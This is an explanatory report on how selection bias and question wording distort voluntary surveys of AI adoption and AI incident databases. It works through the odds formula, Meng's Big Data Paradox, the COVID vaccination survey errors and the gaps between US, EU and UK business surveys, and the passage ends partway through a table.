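# Selection bias in voluntary surveys of AI deployment and in AI incident reports: what it does to risk assessment

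## What do governments need to know about AI in use, and how do they find out?

At the end of 2025 the US Census Bureau put the share of American firms using artificial intelligence (AI) at about 18 per cent. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta surveyed business executives that November and estimated that 78 per cent of the workforce was employed at firms using it.

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve research note, compares the two surveys and rates both as high-quality. The Census Bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS)* defines AI as computer systems and software that can do tasks for which people normally need intelligence, such as making decisions or recognising speech. A system counts as deployed once an organisation or the public uses it, not while a company is still building or testing it. To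 learn where AI has been deployed and where it has gone wrong, governments rely largely on voluntary surveys of firms and on incident reports that few people have to file. The firms that answer and the failures that get reported differ systematically from the missing ones, which causes an error called selection bias. When the difference comes from the subjects' own choice to answer or report, statisticians call it self-selection.

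### The quantities in a risk assessment

*Name it to tame it*, a terminology page from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), treats risk as a function of an event's probability and the severity of its consequences. It gives the example of a chemical plant, where the risk of an explosion is greater if the plant is in a densely populated area. The risk therefore depends on how many people are within reach as well as on the state of the machinery.

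For an AI system, then, a government needs to know where it runs, how many people or decisions it touches, how often it causes harm, and how bad the harm is. Place and number together give the exposure, meaning the number of opportunities for harm. Depending on the system, the unit may be a conversation, an automated decision, a mile driven or a patient treated. The relation between the terms is:

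**expected harm = exposure × harm per exposure × severity**

Suppose a chatbot that advises people on welfare claims holds 2 million conversations a year, one in every 10,000 costs a claimant money, and the average loss is £300. The expected harm is 2,000,000 × 0.0001 × £300, or £60,000 a year. Because the terms are multiplied, an error in any one of them changes the estimate by the same factor. An official who believes the chatbot holds only 500,000 conversations will expect £15,000 of harm, a quarter of the correct figure, even if the other two terms are accurate.

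The relation works best for harms that happen often enough to count. Records cannot supply the rate of a harm that has never happened, so for such harms the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drew on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical argument.

Governments need to track use and harm per use separately because changes in each call for different responses. Suppose that harm from some class of systems doubles in a year. If use has tripled, each use has become safer on average, and existing safeguards may be working. If use has stayed flat, each use has become twice as harmful on average. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) labels the first case "mitigating" and recommends continued monitoring. It labels the second "escalating" and recommends urgent investigation and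 possibly regulation. Officials cannot tell which case applies from a raw count of incidents, because the count depends on how harmful each use is, how much use has grown and how readily people report.

Supervisors use figures on AI use and harm to choose which firms and sectors to examine first. The OECD set up its incident monitor partly to identify AI applications that may need regulatory attention. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) recommended that bodies such as the UK's Central AI Risk Function, which catalogues AI risks for the government, gather evidence of harm from public channels and use it to quantify their risk assessments. A ministry dividing a safety budget between hospitals and call centres needs to know at least the relative exposure of the two. Legislators who set the scope of a rule need to know how use varies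 with firm size. According to the population figures in Allen, exempting firms with fewer than 50 employees would leave out 95 per cent of American firms but only about 27 per cent of employment. Ministers who say that a risk is growing need to know the trend, but a change in reporting habits can make a risk appear to grow when it has not.

### Four sources, and who decides what enters them

General business surveys cover the whole economy. The main American example is the Census Bureau's fortnightly Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS). The Bureau selects businesses by employer identification number, a tax number, from a sampling frame, the list of businesses it could invite. It may ask the same business to report up to five times a year. The sample holds 1.2 million businesses in cohorts of 200,000, and Allen gives an average of about 20,000 answers for each of the last four rounds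 of 2025. That implies a response rate of roughly one in ten invited businesses. The survey is voluntary, so whoever opens the email or letter at the firm decides whether the firm enters the data.

Regulators also survey the firms they supervise. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) began a series of AI surveys in 2019, and the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) covers the fourth. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) describes the aim of the series as a better understanding of AI use by regulated firms. A regulator has a list of every firm it licenses, so its sampling frame should have few gaps. But firms could choose whether to answer the 2026 survey. Berchem's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026) reported that all firms were "encouraged" to complete the questionnaire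 by 31 July. The headline adoption rate of 86 per cent, reported in Jakubowski's *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (2026), therefore describes the firms that chose to reply.

Administrative data are records made for another purpose, such as payments, licences, filings or usage logs. Vehicle crash filings are an example, and Mengesha and colleagues place them in their strongest class of evidence. Officials decided in advance which crashes companies must report, so if companies comply, the records don't depend on which crashes journalists cover. Records of this quality exist for few kinds of AI harm. Usage logs could show exposure for many more, but the company that runs the system holds them and decides what to publish.

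Incident records hold cases of harm. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm may be injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of human rights or of certain legal obligations, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. If a hospital's triage software ranks a stroke patient last, the event is an incident if the patient is harmed as a result and a hazard if a nurse notices in time. Two public collections, the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), draw mainly on news reports, so a case usually enters only after a journalist has heard about it and an editor has chosen to publish it.

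Compulsory collection removes respondents' choice of whether to respond, at least in principle. According to Mengesha and colleagues, as of May 2026 only the European Union and California had laws specifically requiring reports of AI incidents, with New York to follow in 2027. The California and New York laws apply to a few developers of the most advanced models, and cover catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control.

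### How a figure can be wrong

An invented town helps to distinguish the possible errors. It has 100 firms, of which 95 employ 10 people each and five employ 200 each. All five large firms and 25 of the small ones use AI. An adoption rate is the share of some population counted as using AI under a stated question. Counting every firm once gives a firm-weighted rate of 30 per cent. Weighting each firm by its number of workers gives an employment-weighted rate of 64 per cent, because the firms that use AI employ 1,250 of the town's 1,950 workers. Both rates are correct. The Census Bureau's 18 per cent is firm-weighted and the Atlanta Fed's 78 per cent is employment-weighted. Allen thinks this difference, together with the heavier use of AI in large firms, probably explains a considerable share of the gap.

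The town clerk knows none of this and sets out to find the firm-weighted rate.

Sampling noise is error due to chance. If the clerk draws 20 firms at random and all of them reply, the sample will contain six AI users on average, but one draw may contain four and another eight, giving estimates of 20 or 40 per cent. Drawing 50 firms instead roughly halves the typical error.

*Selection bias.* The clerk now writes to all 100 firms, so chance no longer decides which firms are asked. Of the 30 firms that use AI, 18 reply because the subject interests them. Of the 70 that do not, only 21 reply. The clerk counts 18 users among 39 replies and reports a rate of 46 per cent, when the true rate is 30 per cent. If the town had a hundred times as many firms, with the same rates of AI use and reply, the clerk would still get 46 per cent and would be more confident in it.

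A badly worded question can distort the rate even when every firm replies. Suppose the clerk asks whether the firm uses AI to make what it sells. Ten firms that use it only for bookkeeping or hiring truthfully say no, so the rate comes out at 20 per cent. The Census Bureau had a similar problem. Until November 2025 it asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about use "in any of its business functions". Allen notes that reported use in manufacturing rose by 7.5 percentage points between the old series and the new.

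Even when the question is clear and everyone replies, some answers may be untrue. If five owners say no because they do not know that their staff use AI, and eight who have never bought any say yes to look modern, the clerk gets 33 per cent. That is close to the truth, although 13 firms answered wrongly. Allen suspects that executives may now feel pressure to report using AI, whereas security worries may have discouraged them from reporting it soon after generative AI became popular. Nobody has yet established how large these effects are. In late 2025, about 10 to 11 per cent of BTOS respondents said they did not know whether their firm used AI.

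Sending the survey to more firms reduces only random error. Rewording fixes a bad question, and checking answers against purchase records can expose false ones. Selection bias is harder to detect from the survey alone, because the firms that never replied hold the information that would reveal it.

Incident records have the same weakness. If AI tools cause ten harmful failures in the town each year and the local newspaper covers two of them, the reporting probability, or the chance that an incident appears in a given record, is 0.2. If the paper then hires a technology correspondent who covers five of the next year's ten, anyone who relies on the newspaper will see a 150 per cent rise in failures, although the actual number has not changed.

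### What officials and their advisers say they cannot see

The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest thing governments have to a shared account of the evidence. More than 100 independent experts contributed, including nominees from over 30 countries, but it does not state any government's position. Bengio and colleagues found many documented cases of fraud, extortion and sexual imagery made with AI, but little systematic data on how common or severe these harms are. They write that most of the evidence comes from incident databases such as the AIID and AIM. The monthly number of AIM events involving AI-generated content has risen markedly since 2021, but they still find it difficult to say how much AI adds to the overall risk. Embarrassment and fear of further harm also keep victims from reporting. One of the few figures with a denominator comes from a survey of over 16,000 people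 in ten countries, in which 2.2 per cent said that somebody had generated intimate images of them without their consent. That survey also has non-respondents, but its result is a share of a defined group of people, which a count of news stories cannot provide.

Bengio and colleagues report a similar shortage of information about deployment. Policymakers have limited access to information about how developers and deployers test and monitor their systems, and judging whether safeguards work would take more data on real-life use. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma", in which rules made too early may be useless or harmful, while waiting for proof may leave people unprotected. Selection bias makes the dilemma worse, because collecting more evidence with the same bias brings policymakers no closer to proof.

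American officials heard much the same from practitioners. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), held three workshops in 2025 with staff from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports what participants said and reviews 87 papers. The quotations are anonymous, come from notes, and reflect participants' views, not NIST policy. One participant described the exposure problem as "not knowing who's using what systems where", including on personal devices. Another raised severity, wanting to know whether users were children, doctors or people in elder care, because that "changes the stakes". Developers often lack this information too, since they may not learn how customers use a model unless those customers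 monitor it and pass the information on.

Participants complained that incident monitoring depends on news coverage and that organisations lack incentives to report. Rao and colleagues also cite the worry that some harm is spread so thinly over thousands of people that nobody could observe it in any single case. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) adds that monitoring procedures are weak and that reporters have no robust common template. The NIST document covers the monitoring of individual systems and expressly excludes the measurement of adoption, so measuring economy-wide exposure is left to bodies such as the Census Bureau.

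Even a company that asks its own users for feedback faces selection bias. One workshop participant expected that people would ignore automated requests such as pop-up surveys, or that only "people who are unhappy" would reply. If only unhappy users replied, the company would learn what they think but not how many of its other users are content.

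## How does letting people choose whether to answer distort a result?

The clerk's survey of the invented town gave the wrong result because firms that used AI were twice as likely to reply as firms that did not. Simple arithmetic gives the size of the error, and the same arithmetic applies to any voluntary survey in which people answer truthfully.

### The odds formula

The odds of AI use are the number of firms that use AI divided by the number that do not. A rate of 20 per cent means 20 users for every 80 non-users, so the odds are 0.25. The number of users who reply equals the number invited multiplied by their response rate, and the same goes for non-users. Dividing one product by the other gives:

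**observed odds = true odds × (response rate of users ÷ response rate of non-users)**

The town's true odds were 30 ÷ 70, or 0.43. Doubling them gives observed odds of 0.86, which correspond to the clerk's rate of 46 per cent.

A voluntary survey can misstate how many firms use AI if users and non-users answer at different rates. Suppose a statistical office invites 10,000 firms, of which 18 per cent use AI, and that 15 per cent of users and 8 per cent of non-users answer. The office receives replies from 270 users and 656 non-users, and publishes a rate of 29 per cent. If the response rates were reversed, it would receive replies from 144 users and 1,230 non-users, and publish 10 per cent. The office cannot tell from the replies alone whether users or non-users were more likely to answer.

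The response rates affect the published figure only through their ratio. If 75 per cent of users and 40 per cent of non-users replied, the office would have five times as many answers and would still publish 29 per cent. Reminders that double both groups' response rates would also leave the figure unchanged. Reminders help when they work mainly on non-users: if the non-users' response rate rises from 8 to 12 per cent while the users' stays at 15, the published figure falls to about 22 per cent.

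The formula gives little reason to trust a survey's trend when its level is wrong, though officials sometimes do. If true adoption rises from 18 to 30 per cent and the ratio stays the same, the published rate rises from 29 to 45 per cent, a gain of 16 percentage points instead of 12. The ratio can also change. Suppose it falls from 1.9 to 1.2 because AI has become ordinary and users have lost their special interest in answering. If true adoption rises from 18 to 25 per cent over the same period, the published rate falls from 29.2 to 28.6 per cent, and the office reports a small decline while adoption is growing rapidly.

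### The general form

The odds formula covers a yes-or-no question and two groups. Firms differ in their willingness to answer in many more ways than that, and surveys also ask about quantities, such as the share of staff who use AI. A general form comes from Bethlehem (2009), in *Can We Make Official Statistics with Self-Selection Web Surveys?*, written at the Dutch statistics office. Each member of the population has a response propensity, meaning a probability of answering. Then:

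**bias ≈ covariance of response propensity and answer ÷ mean response propensity**

Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together across a population. In the office's survey it is 0.18 × 0.82 × (0.15 − 0.08), or 0.0103. The mean propensity is 0.0926, since 926 of 10,000 firms replied. Dividing the covariance by the mean propensity gives a bias of 0.112, the 11-point gap between 18 and 29 per cent. If willingness to answer is unrelated to the answer, the covariance is zero and there is no bias, however few people reply. If the two are related, a lower mean propensity produces a larger bias for a given covariance.

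Bethlehem shows that the same expression for bias applies to an open web survey and to a random sample in which some people refuse. In practice, the size of the errors can still differ greatly. Before the Dutch election of 2006, three polling firms each questioned between 1,000 and 2,500 members of volunteer web panels. Even after weighting, their forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 to 2 seats per party. Statistics Netherlands drew 2,600 people at random from the population register, interviewed them face to face, and was off by an average of about a third of a seat. The volunteer poll with 2,500 people was no more accurate than the one with 1,000.

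### Meng's identity, and why more volunteers do not help

The Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng rewrote the covariance form so that the amount of data appears separately from its quality. According to Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, for any set of answers:

**error = ρ × √((N − n) ÷ n) × σ**

The error is the average among those who answered minus the true average. N is the number of people or firms in the population, and n is the number who answered. σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the answer varies across the population. For a yes-or-no question with a true share p, it is √(p(1 − p)), which is largest when half the population would say yes. The remaining term, ρ, is the "data defect correlation". It is the correlation, across the whole population, between whether each member answered (1 if they did, 0 if not) and what their answer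 is or would have been. The identity is exact and assumes only that the recorded answers are true.

In the office's survey, N is the 10,000 firms invited, because the respondents chose to answer from within that group. With n at 926, the middle term is 3.13. The standard deviation is 0.384 and ρ is 0.093. The product of the three terms is 0.112, the same 11 points as before. A correlation of 0.093 would count as weak in most research, but here it makes the survey's estimate more than 50% higher than the true rate.

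A random draw keeps ρ very small, typically about 1 ÷ √N. It therefore shrinks as the population grows, and the error depends almost entirely on how many people answer. When people decide for themselves whether to answer, ρ depends on their habits and need not shrink. Suppose the office invites 200,000 firms instead of 10,000 and gets 18,520 replies. None of the three terms changes, so the published rate is still 29 per cent. The usual margin of error, which accounts only for chance, shrinks from about 2.9 points to 0.7. The office is now more confident in a wrong number, which Meng calls the Big Data Paradox.

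The loss can be expressed as an effective sample size, which is the number of randomly chosen firms that would give an equally accurate estimate if they all answered. For the office's survey it is about 12, whether 926 or 18,520 firms reply. Meng calculates that if half of the 230 million Americans eligible to vote in 2016 had answered a survey and ρ had been 0.05, the effective sample size would have been at most 400.

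Very small differences in willingness to answer are enough to distort a result. Meng estimated from a large online survey that ρ was about −0.005 for people who planned to vote for Donald Trump in 2016. If 1 per cent of eligible voters answer in a tied race, that corresponds to a response rate of 0.95 per cent among Trump's supporters and 1.05 per cent among everyone else. About 2.3 million such answers would have been as accurate as a random sample of 400. The error disappears when everybody answers, because the middle term is then zero, but that term is still 1 when half the population answers.

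### The best-measured case

Researchers normally can't calculate ρ, because doing so requires the true average, which the survey is meant to estimate. COVID-19 vaccination in the United States was an exception. State and local offices sent counts of doses to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), while several surveys asked adults whether they had received a dose. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three of these surveys with the CDC's count.

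| Survey | How it found people | Answers, January to May 2021 | Error by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | Invitations in the Facebook news feed | 4,525,633 | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | Texts and emails to randomly chosen households | 606,615 | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | Panel recruited by post from random addresses | 11,421 | 4.2 points |

The Facebook survey collected about 250,000 responses a week, but in April 2021 its effective sample size was below 10. The Household Pulse had lost more than 99 per cent of its effective sample size by May. Axios-Ipsos had about 1,000 responses per round, but its stated uncertainty range contained the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds.

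The two large surveys also overstated the pace of vaccination, because their errors grew from a few percentage points in January to double digits in May. Bradley and colleagues point out that this could happen without anyone changing their habits, since ρ can rise simply because the thing being measured has become more common. The Facebook survey's organisers had warned against relying on its level and recommended comparisons between places and over time. The survey's ranking of states barely matched the CDC's in March but matched it fairly well by May.

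Weighting, which gives more influence to groups that answered too rarely, did not remove the large surveys' errors. The Facebook survey did not weight by education or race, and people without a university degree remained under-represented by nearly 20 points. The Household Pulse weighted by both, but its estimate was still more than 10 points too high in late May. Bradley and colleagues reweighted one Axios-Ipsos round using only the Facebook survey's variables, age and gender. The resulting estimate was 2 points too high, compared with 11 for Facebook, so most of the difference came from how the surveys found their respondents. Political allegiance and rural residence may explain some of the rest. Neither large survey asked about party allegiance or weighted its answers by area within each state.

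Bradley and colleagues calculated ρ from the total error, so it also includes the effect of false answers, such as people claiming a dose they never had. The CDC's count also had delays and gaps. Bradley and colleagues recalculated their results assuming the count was off by 5 or 10 per cent, but they could have missed a more serious fault in state reporting.

Small surveys can also give distorted results. Bradley and colleagues examined three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two of them missed the official figure. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared two surveys in India. One, with a median of 25,000 answers, overestimated vaccine uptake by 37 points on average, and the other, with 2,700, was 14 points too high.

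The conditions behind these errors are common in surveys of AI use. The Census Bureau, which ran the Household Pulse, also runs the BTOS, and both have low response rates. Household Pulse response rates in 2021 were between 6 and 7.4 per cent in the rounds covered by *Reasons for COVID-19 Non-Vaccination from 2021 to 2023*. About 16 per cent of invited firms answered the BTOS questions on AI, according to *The emerging AI 'revolution tranquille' in America* (2025). More educated people are probably more likely to use AI, as they were to be vaccinated, and more willing to fill in an online form.

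The size of the vaccine errors does not carry over to AI surveys, however. Clinics record each vaccine dose, but there is no comparable count of firms that use AI, and making one would require agreement on what counts as AI use, such as whether a spam filter qualifies. The BTOS has one advantage over the Household Pulse, since a list of businesses shows the size and industry of firms that do not respond, and the Bureau can adjust for both. The remaining bias comes from differences in response rates between AI users and non-users of the same size and industry, and it could raise or lower the estimate.

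### Why a low response rate is not proof of bias

A survey's response rate may be a poor guide to its bias, though readers often judge surveys by it. Under the covariance form, a survey answered by 5 per cent of users and 5 per cent of non-users is unbiased, while one answered by 75 per cent of users and 40 per cent of non-users is badly wrong. *The impact of nonresponse rates on nonresponse bias* (Groves and Peytcheva, 2008) tested the relationship on 59 studies designed to measure the bias from missing answers, which supplied 959 estimates for which the true value was available. A survey methodologist's blog post, *response rates and responsive design* (2017), summarises the result as very little correlation between response rate and bias.

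The same blog post describes a re-analysis by Brick and Tourangeau, who noticed that the 959 estimates came from 59 surveys and gave each survey a single score for its overall bias. These scores were more strongly related to the response rate than the separate estimates had been, although the strength of the relationship depended on how they built the score.

The two findings are compatible. Bias depends on the question as well as the survey, because people's reason for not responding may be closely related to one answer and unrelated to another. A business survey with few replies could be accurate about whether firms are hiring and wrong about whether they use AI. Averaging over all the questions in a survey smooths out those differences, which makes the general risk from many missing answers easier to see.

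A 10 per cent response rate in an AI survey leaves room for a large error, and a 95 per cent response rate leaves little. To judge the actual error, an official also needs to know whether the reasons for answering have anything to do with AI.

### Reasons to answer, and reasons to keep quiet

The most obvious reason to answer a survey is interest in its topic. *Hybrid Panels* (2026) measured this by asking individuals whether they would join a survey panel that combined humans with AI. Those who said they probably would had a more favourable attitude to AI, with an average score of 3.63, than those who said they probably would not, who averaged 3.13. Willing respondents were also more often men. Respondents were only stating their intentions, and AI was the panel's main novelty, so these differences may be smaller in a general business survey where AI is one topic among several.

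People's interest in a topic can affect both whether they see a survey invitation and whether they respond. *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) recruited volunteers through professional networks, social media and university mailing lists. Of the 117 people who began the questionnaire, 52 finished it. The paper describes its sample as biased, especially towards highly educated white adults who use AI heavily and can pay for it themselves. Some of that bias comes from where the researchers advertised, and some from who cared enough to take part.

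Sceptics may stay away because they reject the premise. When *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) asked experts when machines would reach human-level ability, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus refused, calling the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". The researchers worried that people like Dreyfus were missing from their results, so they picked 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them by personal email. Three replied, and contrary to the researchers' fear, all three expected such machines earlier than the average respondent in their group. Three replies cannot settle the matter, especially as they came from people who gave in to pressure, but this is a reason not to infer the direction of a bias from one vivid refusal.

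Organised groups can also motivate people to answer. Bethlehem describes a 2005 Dutch book prize that anyone could vote on through a website. Bible societies and Christian media campaigned for a new translation of the Bible that was not among the nominees, and 72 per cent of the more than 90,000 people who took part chose it. A trade association could sway an open consultation on AI in the same way. Such a campaign would have much less effect on a survey that only invited firms can answer.

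A firm's use of AI can also affect whether it answers a survey about it. A company with an AI specialist on staff can complete the form quickly, and a company proud of its new system may welcome the chance to mention it. The closest evidence comes from a survey of innovation, which firms have similar reasons to answer. *A question of context* (Wilhelmsen, 2012) reports an experiment in which Statistics Norway sent the same questionnaire to two random samples of firms with 10 to 49 employees, telling one sample that the law required an answer and the other that answering was voluntary. In the compulsory sample 95 per cent replied, compared with 41 per cent in the voluntary sample.

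Across the nine industries common to both samples, the share of innovating firms was 32 per cent in the compulsory replies and 41 per cent in the voluntary ones. By the odds formula, innovators were about 1.5 times as likely as other firms to answer the voluntary survey. The overall difference was statistically significant, although the samples in most single industries were too small to show a significant difference. Selection may not explain all of it, because a reluctant firm that has to reply can say no to everything to finish the form, which would lower the compulsory figure. Statistics Norway also did not telephone the firms that ignored the voluntary version to find out how they differed.

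No comparable experiment appears to exist for AI use. If firms that use AI were also 1.5 times as likely to answer, and weighting removed none of that difference, the true rate behind the Census Bureau's 18 per cent would be about 13 per cent. If they were only two-thirds as likely to answer, it would be about 25 per cent.

Firms may decline to answer a survey about AI for several reasons. A firm that screens job applicants with software may fear that a written answer will reach a regulator or a claimant's lawyer. Another may regard its use of AI as a trade secret, or its security team may forbid staff to discuss systems with outsiders. The person who receives the form may also not know what colleagues use, and ignoring the form is easier than finding out. The effect of these reasons on response rates to AI surveys has not been measured, so they are only plausible explanations.

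Differences in who answers could matter for risk even if they had no effect on the overall adoption rate. Suppose 1,000 firms use AI, 900 to draft advertisements and 100 to screen job applicants. If 15 per cent of the advertisers and 5 per cent of the screeners answer a survey, the replies come from 135 advertisers and five screeners. Screening then appears to make up less than 4 per cent of AI use, when its true share is 10 per cent. Even if extra replies from enthusiastic advertisers brought the overall adoption rate to the right level, the survey would still understate the use that is more likely to harm someone.

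## Why do business surveys put AI use anywhere from 18 to 88 per cent?

In November 2025 the consultancy McKinsey released a global survey in which 88 per cent of respondents said their organisations regularly used AI, according to PPC Land's *Most companies still pilot AI programs despite widespread adoption*. The US Census Bureau put the share of American firms using AI at 18 per cent at the end of that year. An estimate of exposure based on the McKinsey figure would be almost five times as high as one based on the Census Bureau's.

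The two organisations asked different people about different populations, and they worded their questions differently. Published data show roughly how much each difference matters, at least for the American surveys.

### Six surveys side by side

The share of firms in the BTOS that had used AI in the previous two weeks rose from 17.3 per cent in the first half of November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in the fortnight ending 4 October 2026, and to 25.0 per cent in the latest reading, for the fortnight ending 1 November 2026. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's tabulation of Census data, lists each reading since the Bureau broadened its question.

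The Atlanta Fed's 78 per cent comes from its monthly Survey of Business Uncertainty (SBU), which goes to business executives. The SBU had included AI questions only once by the end of 2025, in November of that year. The Real-Time Population Survey (RPS) surveys individuals about generative AI. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, coordinates a survey of technology use by firms in 32 countries. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) compares that survey with the BTOS.

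When McKinsey repeated its survey in 2026, nearly nine in ten respondents again reported regular use of AI in at least one business function (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* describes the survey as an online questionnaire, open from 4 May to 8 June, with 1,719 responses from 97 countries. McKinsey weights the answers by each country's share of world output, according to the investor Nathan Benaich (2026), whose *AI adoption in 2026* sets the survey beside the BTOS and a spending index.

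The British government commissions telephone interviews. In the second wave, interviewers spoke to 3,503 businesses between 7 January and 21 April 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026). The headline adoption rate rose from 16 to 32 per cent in a year, according to *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026). The design details in the table come from the first wave, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned and describes in *AI Adoption Research*.

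| Survey | Who can be asked | Who answers | Question and period | Weighting | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS (US) | 1.2 million businesses with employees | Whoever handles the form | AI in any business function, past two weeks | Each firm counts once | About 20,000 a round | 18% of firms, Dec 2025; 25%, Nov 2026 |
| SBU (US) | Firms whose executives take part | A senior executive | Any of seven AI technologies, current use | By number of workers | 1,032 | 78% of workforce is at firms using AI |
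| RPS (US) | Individuals | The worker | Generative AI for one's own job, current use | To represent the population | 5,000–6,000 a quarter | 41% of workforce |
| McKinsey (97 countries) | People at organisations of all sizes | Staff at various levels | Regular use in at least one function | By country's share of world output | 1,719 | Nearly 90% of respondents |
| Eurostat (32 countries) | Firms with 10 or more staff | The firm | Any of eight AI technologies, any purpose | Each firm counts once | Differs by country | About 20% of EU firms |
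| UK telephone survey | Firms with 5 or more staff on a commercial list | Person responsible for technology | At least one AI technology, current use | By size and sector | 3,500 in 2025; 3,503 in 2026 | 16%, then 32% |

Answering is voluntary in all of these surveys except Eurostat's, where the rules differ between countries. Telephone surveys of firms can have extremely low response rates. *Business data use and productivity study (wave 2)*, the technical report on another British government survey, gives a response rate of 1.2 per cent overall, with 1.8 per cent by telephone and 0.5 per cent online. At 1.8 per cent, interviewers would have to try about 195,000 firms to complete 3,503 interviews. Weighting by size and sector corrects for reaching too many hotels or too few builders, but not for builders who refused because the call was about AI.

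### What the question counts

For about two years, American surveys found that 35 to 40 per cent of workers used AI on the job, while the BTOS found that only 5 to 7 per cent of firms used it. Several early papers attributed the gap to slow adoption by firms and discussed what that meant for productivity. Economists at the St. Louis Fed concluded that the gap resulted mostly from the survey question.

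The old BTOS question covered only AI used "in producing goods or services". Eurostat data show how much that phrase can exclude. Among EU firms that use AI, 35 per cent use it for marketing and sales, the most common purpose, followed by 31 per cent for organising the business, 23 per cent for accounting and 21 per cent for production. About 4 per cent of all EU firms use AI in production, while about five times as many use it for at least one purpose.

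In November 2025 the Bureau replaced the phrase with "in any of its business functions", and the reported rate of AI use rose from about 10 to 17 per cent within weeks. Under the old wording the rate had risen by 3.9 percentage points in a year, or about a third of a point a month, so almost all of the seven-point jump must come from the change in wording.

The size of the jump also varied by industry in a way that fits this explanation. Allen calculates that reported use rose by 159 per cent in manufacturing and by 47 per cent in professional services. A factory manager can easily separate making the product from writing the advertisements. At a law firm or an advertising agency, almost everything the staff do is part of producing the service, so more of their AI use already counted under the old question.

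The St. Louis Fed's economists had used the European data to predict the result of a broader American question. Across European countries, the share of firms using AI in production is closely related to the share using it for any purpose. From the American production figure for early 2025, about 7 per cent, they predicted that 34 per cent of firms used AI for any purpose. The same method would have predicted 45.4 per cent from the October 2025 production figure of 10 per cent, but the result of the new question was 17 per cent.

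Two differences between the surveys could explain why the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) finds lower AI use than Eurostat. Eurostat leaves out firms with fewer than ten staff, but leaving them out of the BTOS as well makes little difference. The form of the question looks more important. Eurostat asks about each of eight technologies, such as speech recognition and machine learning, while the Census Bureau asks one general question with a few examples. Someone who would not describe an automatic transcription service as "AI" may still tick "speech recognition" on a list. The Bureau found higher rates in two special supplements to the BTOS, one with more technologies and the other with more business functions.

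The projection may also have been too high to begin with. In the European survey, firms report whether they use a technology, then sort their uses into categories, one of which is production. The American survey used the word "producing" in a single question and offered no other category, so some firms that used AI for marketing may have said yes anyway. If so, the old American figure already included some uses that Eurostat would have put in other categories, and multiplying it by a European ratio counted them twice. The industry pattern suggests this happened in services, though nobody has tested it directly.

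The SBU also uses a broad list, with seven categories: autonomous vehicles, data processing with machine learning, image processing with machine learning, robotics, text generation with large language models, visual content creation, and "other". The 78 per cent figure covers all seven, but the share of the workforce is 54 per cent for text generation with language models alone. The remaining 24 points come from firms that use only other items on the list, perhaps a robot arm or a forecasting program bought years before ChatGPT was released.

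The period a question covers seems to matter less than what it counts as AI. The BTOS covers only the previous two weeks, so it would miss a firm that uses AI once a quarter. In the RPS, 40.7 per cent of workers used generative AI for their job at all and 35.2 per cent had used it in the previous week, so counting only the previous week excludes about one user in seven. Daily use was much rarer, at 12 per cent.

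Respondents may also interpret the question more narrowly than its wording requires. The Bureau originally designed it to measure significant use, and Allen suggests that BTOS respondents may have learned to disregard minor or experimental use. A manager whose staff sometimes ask a chatbot to edit an email could reasonably answer no to the Census Bureau and yes to a survey with a list.

In October 2026 the Bureau changed the wording again, because President Donald Trump had issued an executive order that September requiring federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The new term normally refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, which few businesses would say they use. According to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau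 and “Super Intelligence”*, the form sent out since 19 October uses the term "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI.

The headline rate has barely moved since the wording changed. It was 24.6 per cent in the last survey with the old term, then 24.2 and 25.0 per cent in the first two with the new one. More firms do seem unsure whether they use AI. International Business Times UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) put the share answering "do not know" at 13.9 per cent, up from 10 to 11 per cent at the end of 2025, though nobody has shown that the new term caused the increase. The rate in health care and social assistance fell from 27.6 to 24.6 per cent in the first survey with the new wording. But it had also fallen by three points in February 2026, when the question had not changed, so the later fall may be chance.

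### Counting firms and counting workers

Allen thinks the most important source of the differences is the mix of firms in each survey and the unit it counts. Readers can use published data to check how much weighting by employment raises the rate of AI use.

The table below combines the population shares in Allen with the BTOS adoption rates that Willison charted, averaged over the six surveys up to 4 October 2026. Allen merges the four smallest size groups by averaging their rates, and doing the same here gives 22.6 per cent for firms with fewer than 50 workers.

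| Workers at the firm | Share of firms | Share of employment | Firms using AI (BTOS) |
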